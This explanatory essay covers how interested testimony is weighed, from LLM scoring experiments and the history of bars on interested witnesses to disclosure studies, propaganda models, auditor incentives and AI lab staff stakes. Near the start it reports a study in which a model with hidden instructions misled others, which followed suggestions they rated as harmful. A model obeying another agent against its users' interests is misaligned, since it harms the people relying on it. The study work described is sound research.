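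Loi's earlier exploratory runs with Claude Sonnet 4 did include arguments without an author. An argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing scored 0.65 without a name and 0.60 under the name of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat. The model's reason for the lower score was that the position seemed inconsistent with her party's. In another run, an argument for loosening the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, on the reasoning that the case must be strong to have overcome his preferences. An unexpected author therefore lowered the score in one run and raised it in the other. Each run was a single conversation in which the model was given the same text several times, so the order of the names may have affected the scores.

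Models can also give too much weight to rank. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added a misleading note to questions that one model otherwise almost always answered correctly. Signing the note as a session organiser or a named professor of the subject, instead of as another participant, raised the error rate by about 10 percentage points, or about 25 points if the note also gave a false reason. The professor's name had nearly the same effect as the organiser's. This suggests that the model was responding to authority in general and not to knowledge of the subject, although its response might be sensible if organisers tend to know the answers.

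When models have to find conflicts of interest themselves, they can be too quick to flag them and too quick to accept that there are none. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) had several models assess papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 Nano sometimes flagged university funding as a potential conflict. In many other cases, the models, especially GPT-5 Nano, relied on the paper's own statement that its authors had no conflicts.

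A model may also recognise bad advice and follow it anyway. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models 24 practical tasks, such as choosing a second-hand listing that wasn't a scam. A second model offered suggestions, and in some runs it had hidden instructions to mislead the first. In those runs, success rates fell by 41 percentage points from an average of about 70% without advice. Yet when asked to estimate how much following each suggestion would help, the models rated the harmful suggestions below zero on average and the helpful ones above zero.

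## What happened when courts barred interested witnesses?

Judges in England and America once barred interested witnesses from testifying, so jurors could not decide for themselves how far to trust them. In the 1830s, most civil trials went ahead without sworn evidence from the plaintiff, the defendant, their spouses, or anyone else with a financial stake in the verdict. England abandoned this rule in stages between 1833 and 1898, after a long argument about whether it prevented false testimony or only deprived courts of evidence.

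### Who couldn't testify

Courts barred interested witnesses mainly because they feared perjury. In *Holland v. Ingram*, a South Carolina decision of 1852, Judge O'Neall wrote that interest excludes a witness "because of the weakness of our nature", which might tempt the witness to swear falsely. Judges also thought the rule protected witnesses, since a false oath was a sin as well as a crime.

Courts barred witnesses who had any financial interest in the case, however small. According to *Bringing Out the Truth*, an 1851 article in Charles Dickens's magazine *Household Words*, an interest of one farthing (a quarter of a penny) had been enough to disqualify a witness only eight years earlier.

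Courts barred a witness only if he had a legal interest in the case, meaning that the verdict itself would make him richer or poorer. Judge Nash gave the example of a son in *The State, to the Use of James B. Bishop vs. Henderson Poteet*, a North Carolina case tried in 1845. The son could testify for his father in a suit over everything the father owned, however much he hoped to inherit it. The instant the father died, the son had a direct share in the estate and could no longer testify.

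Barnard, the witness in Nash's case, had passed some promissory notes to an officer for collection as a favour to the plaintiff. The plaintiff had given him money for a similar favour before, so Barnard expected a present if the plaintiff won, though nobody had promised him anything. Nash held that the jury could hear Barnard's testimony. He wrote that in doubtful cases modern judges preferred to let an interest count against a witness's credibility (discounting) rather than bar the witness from testifying (exclusion).

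The witness in *Holland v. Ingram* had been promised money if the plaintiffs won. O'Neall thought it a "monstrous proposition" to let such a man take the oath, and said he would make a rule to keep the witness out if none existed. Judge Wardlaw dissented in a single sentence, saying that the objection should have gone to the witness's credibility. O'Neall had himself remarked that neither judge nor jury could believe this man. If so, hearing him would have done little harm. Excluding a witness improves the verdict only if jurors would have believed the testimony and been wrong to do so.

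The legal test was also a poor measure of the temptation to lie. Barnard's hope of a present may have swayed him as much as a promise would have, and a son has far more reason to lie for his father's whole estate than a stranger has to lie for a farthing. Witnesses could often remove the bar by signing a release giving up their interest, but the US Supreme Court refused to let parties do this, reasoning that public policy forbids people to be witnesses in their own cause.

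### Bentham's attack

In *Rationale of judicial evidence, specially applied to English practice* (1827), the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that courts should exclude evidence only when the delay and expense of getting it would probably outweigh its value, and never because of the risk of deception. In *The Works, Volume VI*, he called exclusion "a False Security against Deception".

His argument starts from the fact that every witness has motives, and that any motive can lead to the truth as well as to a lie. A merchant who wants to win a lawsuit has a reason to lie if the facts are against him, but a reason to be accurate if they are on his side. Witnesses who lie also risk punishment and disgrace, so an interest leads a witness to lie only when it outweighs those risks. The lie then misleads the court only if the witness can keep it consistent under questioning.

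Bentham applied the same reasoning to convicted criminals, whom the courts also refused to hear. In *The Rationale of Punishment*, he imagines a habitual perjurer who is the only witness to a beating. The attacker and the victim are both too poor to bribe him, so he has no reason to lie, but the court turns him away and the attacker goes free. Bentham would have told the jury about the witness's record and let it decide. He expected jurors to distrust such a man too much, if anything, and admitted that their verdicts might be much the same as under the old rule. He still favored the change because the old rule let people know in advance that a crime was safe to commit if the only witness was barred from testifying.

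### The repeal

Parliament admitted interested witnesses one group at a time:

| Year of the act | Who could testify for the first time |
|---|---|
| 1833 | Witnesses whose only interest was that the verdict might help or hurt them as evidence in a later case |
| 1843 (Lord Denman's Act) | Other interested witnesses, but not the parties; convicted criminals |
| 1846 | Parties to small claims in the new County Courts |
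| 1851 (Lord Brougham's Act) | Parties to other civil cases |
| 1853 | Husbands and wives of the parties in civil cases |
| 1898 | Defendants in criminal trials generally |

The *Civil Procedure Act, 1833* removed a witness's interest by preventing anyone from later using the verdict for or against the witness. The *Evidence Act, 1843* left the interest in place and let the jury weigh it. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Solicitor-General urged the Commons during debate on the 1843 bill to let interested witnesses testify and "trust the jury" to judge them after cross-examination. He complained that the old rule excluded people just when their evidence was most wanted. Another member argued that Parliament would have to admit the plaintiff and defendant next, because they were no more interested than the witnesses the bill would admit.

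In April 1851, Brougham proposed to the Lords that parties to a lawsuit be allowed to testify. His speech in Hansard deals first with perjury. He argued that a party willing to lie could already get somebody else to do it, and that friends and employees who lied out of loyalty would feel less shame than a man whom everyone could see lying for his own gain. Parties would also be easier to catch than ordinary witnesses, who could learn one small part of a false story, because a party had to account for the whole dispute and an opponent who had been there could contradict him. Brougham added that the courts already accepted sworn written statements from parties, which lawyers drafted in private and nobody could cross-examine on the spot.

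The rule also favoured people with staff. A tradesman's clerk could swear to a conversation with a customer, but the customer could not testify in reply. *Household Words* added the example of a shopkeeper who served a customer with no one else present. If the customer refused to pay, the shopkeeper had no witness and might never go to court. In these disputes, excluding interested testimony left jurors with one side's story or none, rather than with neutral evidence.

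Brougham's best evidence came from the County Courts, which had tried more than 1.8 million cases in four years with the parties testifying. He said that in 46 survey replies from their judges, only one judge called the practice harmful. One judge reported that in about a thousand cases, defendants had disputed the whole claim only 64 times and won 27 of those. Brougham took this as a sign that most defences were honest, but it is weak evidence, because a defendant who lied successfully would also have won. The judges were also assessing their own courts, and some admitted that perjury was common there, a point Brougham played down.

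The Lord Chancellor replied that the people who know most about a dispute also have the greatest interest in misrepresenting it. He had long experience of arbitration and said that good arbitrators almost never examined the parties, because it usually made the truth harder to find. He warned that some witnesses could lie gracefully, while an honest but slow one would get confused and look guilty. Brougham answered that this is true of every witness, interested or not.

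Lord Campbell, the Chief Justice, was still reluctant to let parties testify in their own favour and would have preferred to let each side question the other. This would have produced testimony against interest, but an honest party with no other witness would still have lost. County Court judges had told Campbell that they couldn't do justice unless people could speak for themselves, and he eventually leaned towards the bill. The Spectator thought that if interest made testimony less valuable, it was more rational to reject the testimony after weighing it than before.

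### Did perjury increase?

Parties began to testify in the higher courts on 1 November 1851. In 1852 there were about three times as many prosecutions and convictions for perjury as in 1850. Some judges kept both parties in court until the verdict and then had the loser charged.

The increase in perjury prosecutions doesn't show that witnesses had become less honest. Another act of 1851, which Campbell sponsored, let more courts order these prosecutions and helped to pay for them. Some increase was also inevitable, because people who had never been allowed to testify could now commit perjury in the witness box, even if they lied no more often than anyone else. Supporters of the reform suspected that hostile judges were using prosecutions to frighten parties out of testifying.

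After a brief surge, the number of perjury prosecutions had levelled off by the 1870s. Fewer of them came from civil cases, and sentences were getting lighter. Prosecutions increasingly arose from disputes over paternity, poaching and drink licences, and most of the defendants were poor. People may have been lying as much as ever in other kinds of case. Bentham had put punishment first among the safeguards against false testimony, but the courts came to rely on cross-examination instead. In 1904 the American scholar John Henry Wigmore called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Barristers, who made their living from cross-examination, had promoted it keenly.

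Lawyers who had distrusted Brougham's Act were praising it within a decade, and Parliament never brought the old rule back. Trials evidently remained workable, despite some opponents' fears. It is much harder to tell whether verdicts became more accurate, because that would require knowing who was actually in the right. Neither the prosecution figures nor the lawyers' approval can settle that question.

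### Exclusions that survive

*Some Observations on the Law of Evidence* describes how the exclusion of spouses' testimony, like some other old exclusions, survived on a new justification. Judges had defended it by arguing that husband and wife had the same interests. When interest stopped being a bar to testifying, they decided that the rule's true basis was harmony and confidence in marriage. American courts still protect many private conversations between spouses for that reason, even when testimony about them would be reliable.

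Many American states also have a "dead man's statute", which limits what an interested person may say in court about dealings with someone who has since died. The worry is that only one of them can now give an account. But a carer who really lent money to a dying patient may be unable to prove it, which is the loss Bentham complained of.

If a person who witnesses a will is also due to inherit under it, English law normally voids the gift but still lets the witness testify. Like the act of 1833, this removes the witness's interest instead of excluding the testimony.

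### Paying expert witnesses

A fixed fee was never an interest in the old legal sense, because the expert earns it whoever wins. Courts allow such fees because expert work can take a long time and few experts would do it unpaid. An engineer may need weeks to work out why a car's brakes failed, while a bystander who saw the crash only has to describe it.

In most places, however, it is improper to pay an expert a fee that depends on the outcome, according to the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers. Guidance for the English civil courts forbids it too. O'Neall objected to this arrangement, although the rule now mainly restrains the people who hire the witness. The rule doesn't remove the expert's stake entirely, because an expert who disappoints the lawyers may not get another case. In Murrie's experiment, forensic psychologists leaned towards the side they thought had hired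 them, even without a bonus for winning. Under English procedure, an expert's duty to the court also overrides any duty to whoever is paying, but a sincerely biased expert will believe he has already complied.

In American federal courts, an expert hired to testify in a civil case must normally provide a written report that states their fee and lists the cases in which they testified during the previous four years. The opposing lawyer can ask about both in front of the jury. The list is often more useful than the fee, because testifying forty times, always for manufacturers, shows that a witness tends to favor them, or at least that lawyers expect this.

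American judges may also keep an expert's opinion from the jury, though they are supposed to base that decision on the expert's methods rather than pay. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed a morning-sickness drug, Bendectin, for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court held that trial judges must check whether scientific testimony rests on reliable methods, and sent the case back to a lower court. There, in 1995, Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that being paid doesn't necessarily make an expert unreliable, since few experts testify out of charity. But he thought it very significant whether an expert's opinion came from research begun independently of the lawsuit or was formed in order to testify, because existing research was less likely to have been shaped by the prospect of a fee.

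Kozinski did not bar research done for litigation. A party could still support it by showing that it had passed peer review, or by explaining the method and pointing to an objective source, such as a published article, to show that other scientists used it. He also made an exception for fields such as fingerprint analysis, which exist largely to serve the courts. The families' experts had not published their work on Bendectin, and the families lost.

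This test catches an interest that comes from the litigation but can miss a company's interest in its own product. A company's research on its product usually begins long before anyone sues, so it may look independent of the litigation even though the company paid for all of it. Kehoe's studies of lead would probably have passed. People who say a product injured them, by contrast, may have no research to cite until their lawyers commission some.

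The Supreme Court has refused to use research because of who funded it. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), a case about damages for an oil spill in Alaska, the justices noted a body of mock-jury experiments on how unpredictable such awards are. They declined to rely on it because Exxon had paid for part of the work, and they did not discuss the quality of the experiments. The court still cut the damages from $2.5 billion to about $500 million, partly because it found other evidence that awards were unpredictable.

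## Does discounting correct bias, and what works better?

When courts stopped barring interested witnesses, they left jurors to discount the testimony, much as readers now have to discount sponsored research. A discount of the right size can make listeners' confidence right on average, so that claims they consider 60% likely turn out to be true about 60% of the time, but no discount can recover the information that bias removed.

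### What a perfect discount leaves out

The sponsor in the earlier example runs twenty studies of a product and publishes only a success. If sponsors test 1,000 products this way and half of them work, all 500 working products will have a success to publish, and so, by luck, will about 320 of the useless ones. A reader who takes each success at face value will be 94% confident that each of the 820 products works. A reader who allows for the selection will be 61% confident in each, which matches the proportion that work.

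A reader who discounts the published results still can't tell which products work. Discounting corrects the reader's overconfidence in the 320 useless products, but it makes the reader doubt the 500 good ones just as much. The unpublished results would have shown which products work, because a working product succeeds in about 16 of its 20 studies and a useless one in about one.

Oostrom estimates, very roughly, that properly discounting sponsored psychiatric trials would reduce drug approvals by 10% and prescriptions by 8% to 18%. That might spare some patients a weak drug, but doctors still wouldn't have the missing trials, which could show them which drugs were weak.

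Even the limited benefit depends on listeners choosing the right discount, and on experts and sponsors not changing their behaviour in response.

### Advisers who exaggerate after disclosing

Listeners can discount an interest only if they know about it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that disclosure is the one constant in policies on conflicts of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether disclosure helps the people it is meant to protect in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail.

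The researchers recruited 147 students to act as advisers or estimators. An adviser examined a jar of coins closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one version of the experiment, the estimator read about this conflict in a note in large type under the suggestion. The six jars were worth $18.16 on average.

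| Average per jar | Adviser gained from accuracy | Adviser gained from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gained from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

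Disclosing a conflict of interest made the advice worse. Advisers with a secret conflict suggested values $3.32 above their own private estimates, while those with a disclosed conflict went $7.10 above. Estimators seem to have discounted more after a disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their errors clearly grew, and their earnings fell by about a fifth, though the drop in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

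The average guess after disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly the true average because guesses that were far too high cancelled out guesses that were far too low. Individually, these estimators made the largest errors.

That average was partly due to luck. People tend to underestimate jars of coins, and even the private estimates of advisers who gained from accuracy averaged only $15.62. An exaggerated suggestion could therefore be closer to the truth than an honest one, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up less accurate.

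Cain and his colleagues addressed this problem in a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses. Advisers knew more about the local market and judged it fairly well. The houses had sold for about $190,000, but advisers suggested $236,137 on average when their conflict was undisclosed and $255,394 when it was disclosed. This time disclosure led estimators to discount the advice significantly, and discounting tended to improve their guesses. But the effects on earnings were similar to those in the coin experiment.

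A follow-up by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers who expect a discount may inflate their advice to offset it, as the consultant does in Crawford and Sobel's model. They may also feel that a client who has had fair warning is responsible for the outcome, which makes misleading the client seem less wrong. The researchers call this moral licensing.

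A warning may also fail because people can't ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students for facts such as the population of the United States, after suggesting a figure that was 50% too high or too low. They told some students that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answers up or down. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

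Advisers in these experiments had little to lose by exaggerating. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers a reason for restraint by having clients rate them and letting later clients see the ratings. An adviser earned 75 cents each time a client consulted them and another 50 cents if the client then picked a particular jar. Advisers systematically overvalued the jar that paid them more only when their incentive was disclosed. This suggests that a warning can weaken the norm that made advisers careful, but the result needs repeating because only 18 people played the adviser in each version.

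Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) object in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A patient whose doctor sincerely overrates a drug gets no such signal. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but the objection is reasonable.

Field studies have also had mixed results. According to Deck and Tracy, a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, both branded and generic. In another study, telling patients about their doctors' financial ties made them more aware of the ties but didn't change their trust or attendance at appointments. Where states published companies' payments to doctors, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

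The coin and house experiments are most relevant to advisers who can say whatever they like. A consultant can easily raise an estimate to offset a discount. A company that has already fixed the design of a drug trial cannot do this as easily, although it can still word its conclusions more strongly.

### Pressure to comply

Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. A patient whose surgeon admits to earning more from an operation may worry that declining it will seem like an accusation. In experiments published in 2013, Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain found that people trusted advice less when the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow it. Cain had earlier suggested that this happens partly because people often feel obliged to satisfy someone's interest once both sides know about it.

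The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict of interest, and when people could decide in private or change their minds later. Readers of a journal article don't have to face its author, so a printed funding statement probably creates little of this pressure.

### True results, selectively shared

In 1954 the Tobacco Industry Research Committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. It emphasised research that suited the industry and questioned the rest. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model to study how much harm an interested party can do by promoting other people's honest work.

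In the model, a group of scientists compares two options. Option A succeeds half the time and option B slightly more often, for instance 55% of the time, but the scientists don't know whether B is slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each starts with a random degree of confidence in B. In every round, those who favour B try it several times, while the others use A and produce no new evidence. Everyone then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. The process stops when everyone has given up on B or everyone is at least 99% sure that it is better.

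Policymakers in the model begin by doubting B. They do no research, but learn from some of the scientists and hear from a propagandist who wants them to prefer A. The propagandist reads every study and passes on the ones in which B did badly. The scientists often discovered that B was better while the policymakers became nearly certain that it was worse.

No one has to fake results, because small studies often give misleading results by chance. If B succeeds 55% of the time and each study has ten trials, B will succeed in fewer than half the trials in about 26% of studies. With 100 trials per study, that share falls to about 13%, and with 1,000 it is under 0.1%, so the propagandist has almost no misleading studies to send. This is why policymakers in the model did much better when scientists ran a few large studies instead of many small ones.

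Suppose 20 scientists each test B ten times a round. Their average results move a policymaker towards the truth, while the propagandist's selection of results moves the policymaker away from it. By my calculation, the policymaker has to follow about 16 of the 20 scientists for the first effect to outweigh the second.

If policymakers recognise results they have already seen and don't count them twice, following nine is enough.

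More research doesn't necessarily help. If policymakers have time to follow only a few scientists, each additional scientist mainly gives the propagandist more misleading results to choose from.

Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist run studies and publish only the convenient ones. The best strategy is then to split the work into tiny studies. If a propagandist who can run 1,000 trials of B put them all in one large study, it would almost certainly favour B and have to go unpublished. If the same trials were run as 1,000 studies of one patient each, B would fail in about 450 of them, and the propagandist could publish those. Independent scientists do help in this version, because the propagandist can't use their results.

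Discounting papers for their authors' conflicts of interest doesn't protect readers from selective sharing, because the shared studies come from researchers who have no conflicts. Readers would have to discount the whole collection for the interest of whoever assembled it. The model's policymakers instead treat each study as if it had reached them by chance, so the results show how easily selection misleads trusting listeners, not wary ones. A policymaker who knew that 20 studies existed and received only the five unfavourable ones could infer that the other 15 were not unfavourable, but outsiders seldom know how many studies there are.

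Well-meaning people can have a similar effect. In another version, policymakers get all their information from a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round, which slows their acceptance of the better option. The Fairness Doctrine imposed a similar rule on American broadcasters from 1949 to 1987, requiring balanced coverage of controversial subjects.

### Honest researchers with convenient methods

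A sponsor can also bias a field by choosing whose work to fund. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) takes its main example from heart medicine. An irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, precedes most heart attacks, so many cardiologists in the 1970s and 1980s expected drugs that suppressed arrhythmias to save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and wanted to find out whether patients on the drugs lived longer, which would take years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed arrhythmias, which took days or weeks.

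Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker measure. Those researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

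Morganroth had recommended the same methods before he worked with industry, so there is no sign that money changed his mind. Holman and Bruner built a model to check whether choosing whom to fund could bias a field by itself. In the model, twenty researchers compare giving a drug with withholding it. Patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% with it, but researchers define success differently, so the drug looks better under some methods than others. Each round, every researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option seems better, and also learns from colleagues' results. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement adopts the method of an existing researcher, most likely one who runs many trials.

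A company then pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look at least three percentage points better than it is. Suppose everyone was running 75 trials, five researchers qualify, and the company pays for 100 more each. The five now run 44% of all trials instead of 25%, and train roughly the same share of newcomers. The money doesn't directly change anyone's beliefs or methods, but in the simulations it made the group less likely to reach the right answer.

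Discounting company-funded papers would have helped at first, because companies were picking the researchers with the most favourable methods. But by 1986 researchers without industry money were also judging drugs by whether they suppressed arrhythmias. A reader who checked only for funding would have fully trusted these researchers' papers.

Independent funding can make the problem worse. Suppose a public agency supports anyone who runs more than 75 trials. A researcher with 60 doesn't qualify, but 20 company-funded trials bring the total to 80, so the agency funds that researcher too. In the model, public funding improved the group's accuracy if the agency ignored industry-funded work when choosing whom to support, and reduced it if the agency counted that work.

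The simulated researchers never abandon a bad method, but real cardiologists eventually ran the trial that exposed one, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead it. The model is therefore more useful for explaining how a field can go wrong than for predicting how long the error will last.

### What a uniform discount does to careful experts

Scientists who work in industry often resent having their testimony discounted. Holman and Bruner quote three who called it "completely irrational", because companies, governments and universities all hire from the same graduate programmes. Shared training doesn't rule out a funding effect, and it doesn't affect which studies a company publishes. But the three have a point if readers discount everyone in industry equally.

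Suppose half of an industry's laboratories are careful and half are careless. Careful laboratories call 90% of safe products and 10% of unsafe products safe, while careless ones call 70% of safe products and 30% of unsafe products safe. A reader who can't tell the laboratories apart, and who starts out 50% confident that a product is safe, should be 80% confident after a favourable report. If the reader knew the report came from a careful laboratory, 90% would be justified. If care costs money and doesn't make readers more confident in a laboratory's reports, careful laboratories have a reason to stop paying for it. Once they all stop, a favourable report justifies only 70% confidence.

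The doctors in Kesselheim's experiment created this kind of incentive when they penalised rigorous company trials as much as poor ones. The old courts created it in its strongest form by excluding all interested witnesses. A discount that shrinks when a sponsor accepts safeguards would instead encourage sponsors to accept them. Respondents in Barrios and colleagues' study did something similar when they gave more trust to a paper whose data supplier had waived its right of review.

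### Should reviewers score funding as a bias?

Systematic reviewers have to make this choice formally, because they rate each study's risk of bias. In 2013 Cochrane published two editorials on whether the rating should include funding. Lisa Bero, a co-author of Cochrane's review of industry sponsorship, argued that it should. Her reason was that sponsored trials favour the sponsor more often even when they pass the standard checks, so the checks must be missing something. Jonathan Sterne, who had helped to develop the checks, disagreed because funding isn't itself a flaw in a study. He thought reviewers should look for the flaws it may lead to, such as selective reporting.

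Oostrom's later results give each of them some support. Most of the sponsorship effect in psychiatric trials seemed to come from unpublished trials. As Sterne's argument implies, lowering each published trial's score wrongly treats this as a defect in those trials. But reviewers can't inspect trials they don't know about, and sponsorship is a useful sign that some may be missing. It therefore seems better to consider funding when judging the whole body of evidence than to mark down every company-sponsored trial.

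Cochrane's revised 2019 tool for assessing bias in trials, whose development Sterne led, has no separate item for funding. But reviewers following Cochrane's handbook should record who paid for each trial and consider whether that raises concerns. AMSTAR 2, a checklist for judging reviews, includes an item on whether the reviewers reported the funding of the studies they included. By contrast with Cochrane's tool, the Navigation Guide, a method for reviews in environmental health, counts a financial conflict as a separate risk of bias.

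### Changing who pays the auditor

Scores and discounts don't change the expert's incentives. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that did. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured the pollution and reported it to the state regulator. A factory could choose an auditor known to be lenient. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, less than the measurements usually cost, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

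The regulator already distrusted these reports so much that it barely reviewed them. In effect, it gave them no weight, which protected it from false readings but didn't help it identify which factories were breaking the law.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half, they made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor at random, so the factory could no longer choose.
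- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits, often placing it just below the limit. The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to believe the new reports. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

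Some firms audited factories in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the factories under the new rules. The main cause of misreporting was therefore the arrangement auditors worked under, and a regulator that tried to sort honest auditors from dishonest ones would have missed it.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. Higher pay alone, for example, wouldn't stop a factory from bribing its auditor. The method also relied on a regulator with the power to close a factory, and on something that another engineer could measure again within days, whereas few expert opinions can be checked so quickly.

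### Registration, open data and joint tests

Registration leaves the sponsor in charge of a study but lets readers assume that unpublished results were unfavorable. If a sponsor publishes every success, and a product has twenty registered studies but only one published success, readers can be almost certain that the product is useless, which they could not have learned by discounting the published study.

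Oostrom found a smaller sponsorship effect among registered trials than among unregistered ones, though the evidence for the difference is fairly weak. A 2007 US law requires sponsors to report the results of many trials, but enforcement is weak. Compliance is estimated at below half, and as of 2020 regulators had never fined anyone for breaking the law.

Open data lets outsiders check what a sponsor did with its results. In 2001 a paper on a trial funded by the maker of paroxetine reported that the drug was effective for depressed adolescents. Joanna Le Noury and colleagues later gained access to the trial's data, and in 2015 they published a new analysis that found no benefit over a placebo and an increase in harms. Discounting the original paper would have made doctors less confident of the benefit, but it wouldn't have revealed the harms. Some of the new analysts had worked for people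 suing the company, so they had a stake too. Access to data is therefore most useful when people with different interests all have it.

Experts who disagree can also design a test together. In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez got opposite results on whether people work harder towards goals they have helped to set. They planned joint experiments, with their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator, and traced most of the disagreement to differences in their instructions. Erez had told people their goals curtly, while Latham had explained the reasons for them. Readers would not have discovered this by discounting either researcher for loyalty to a theory.

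A joint test requires both sides to agree beforehand on which results would count against them, and an expert who is winning the public argument has little reason to agree. Kehoe and Patterson could have measured lead in the same blood samples in Patterson's filtered-air laboratory. But Kehoe already held most of the data, and his sponsor could only lose from a fair comparison.

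## Should the word of AI lab staff be discounted?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build the most capable AI models and hold most of the evidence about them, much as Kehoe once held most of the data on lead. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the big labs work with new models for weeks before the public sees them. Outsiders therefore depend on lab staff to tell them what the models can do and whether they are safe enough to use. Some staff also warn that future models could kill everyone. Staff have a clear financial reason to exaggerate both the models' abilities and their safety, but people disagree about whether money encourages or discourages these warnings.

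### What staff stand to gain or lose

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company sold them at $83 each, valuing it at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders sold more than 23 million of their shares, worth at least $1.9 billion, and kept far more. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) puts chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at 1.3%. A 10% fall in the share price would cost him nearly $2 billion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that analysts expected the listing to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper.

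OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out taking the company public in 2026, citing unfinished safety work, according to Ma's *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, has since said that it should be ready to go public in 2027. With a listing ahead, OpenAI's staff have a reason to care what investors think.

Some Anthropic employees have pledged shares to charity, but they still have an interest in the share price, because someone who plans to give away $5 million in shares wants those shares to keep their value.

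Staff also have careers to protect. Only a few employers build the most capable models, and researchers who leave lose access to those models. Some departing staff have had to choose between money and the freedom to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Scott Alexander writes on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that refusing could have cost Kokotajlo $2 million in shares.

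Such clauses make silence less informative. Suppose that 30% of the people who leave a careless lab have something damaging to report, but only 5% of those who leave a careful one do. If ten people leave, all are free to talk and none complains, a listener who began at 50% should be about 95% confident that the lab is careful. If a clause silences nine out of ten people who would have complained, the listener should be only about 56% confident. But a complaint is still equally strong evidence that the lab is careless, because people who leave a careless lab are still six times as likely to complain as people who leave a careful one.

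| Stake | Claims of capability | Assurances of safety | Warnings of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Encourages them | Encourages them | Could do either |
| A career at the lab | Encourages them | Encourages them | Discourages any that go further than the company's own |
| A non-disparagement clause | Hides doubts about them | Hides evidence against them | Discourages them |
| A reputation for having warned early | Encourages them | Discourages them | Encourages them |

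### Claims of capability

Customers can test a released model for themselves. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and customers paying that much would probably notice if the models didn't work. The revenue is therefore decent evidence, independent of what staff say, that the models are useful. It is much weaker evidence for claims about unreleased models or work inside the lab.

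One such claim is Anthropic's figure that its model, Claude, "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Anthropic says it used its own models to make the ratings. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation without the company's records, and the company has a reason to want a high number. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as saying that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Investors would see a high figure as evidence that the plan is working. Critics who think the company is moving too fast can also cite it, so the interest isn't entirely one-sided. But a self-assessment that nobody else can check deserves a large discount when it supports the company's business plan.

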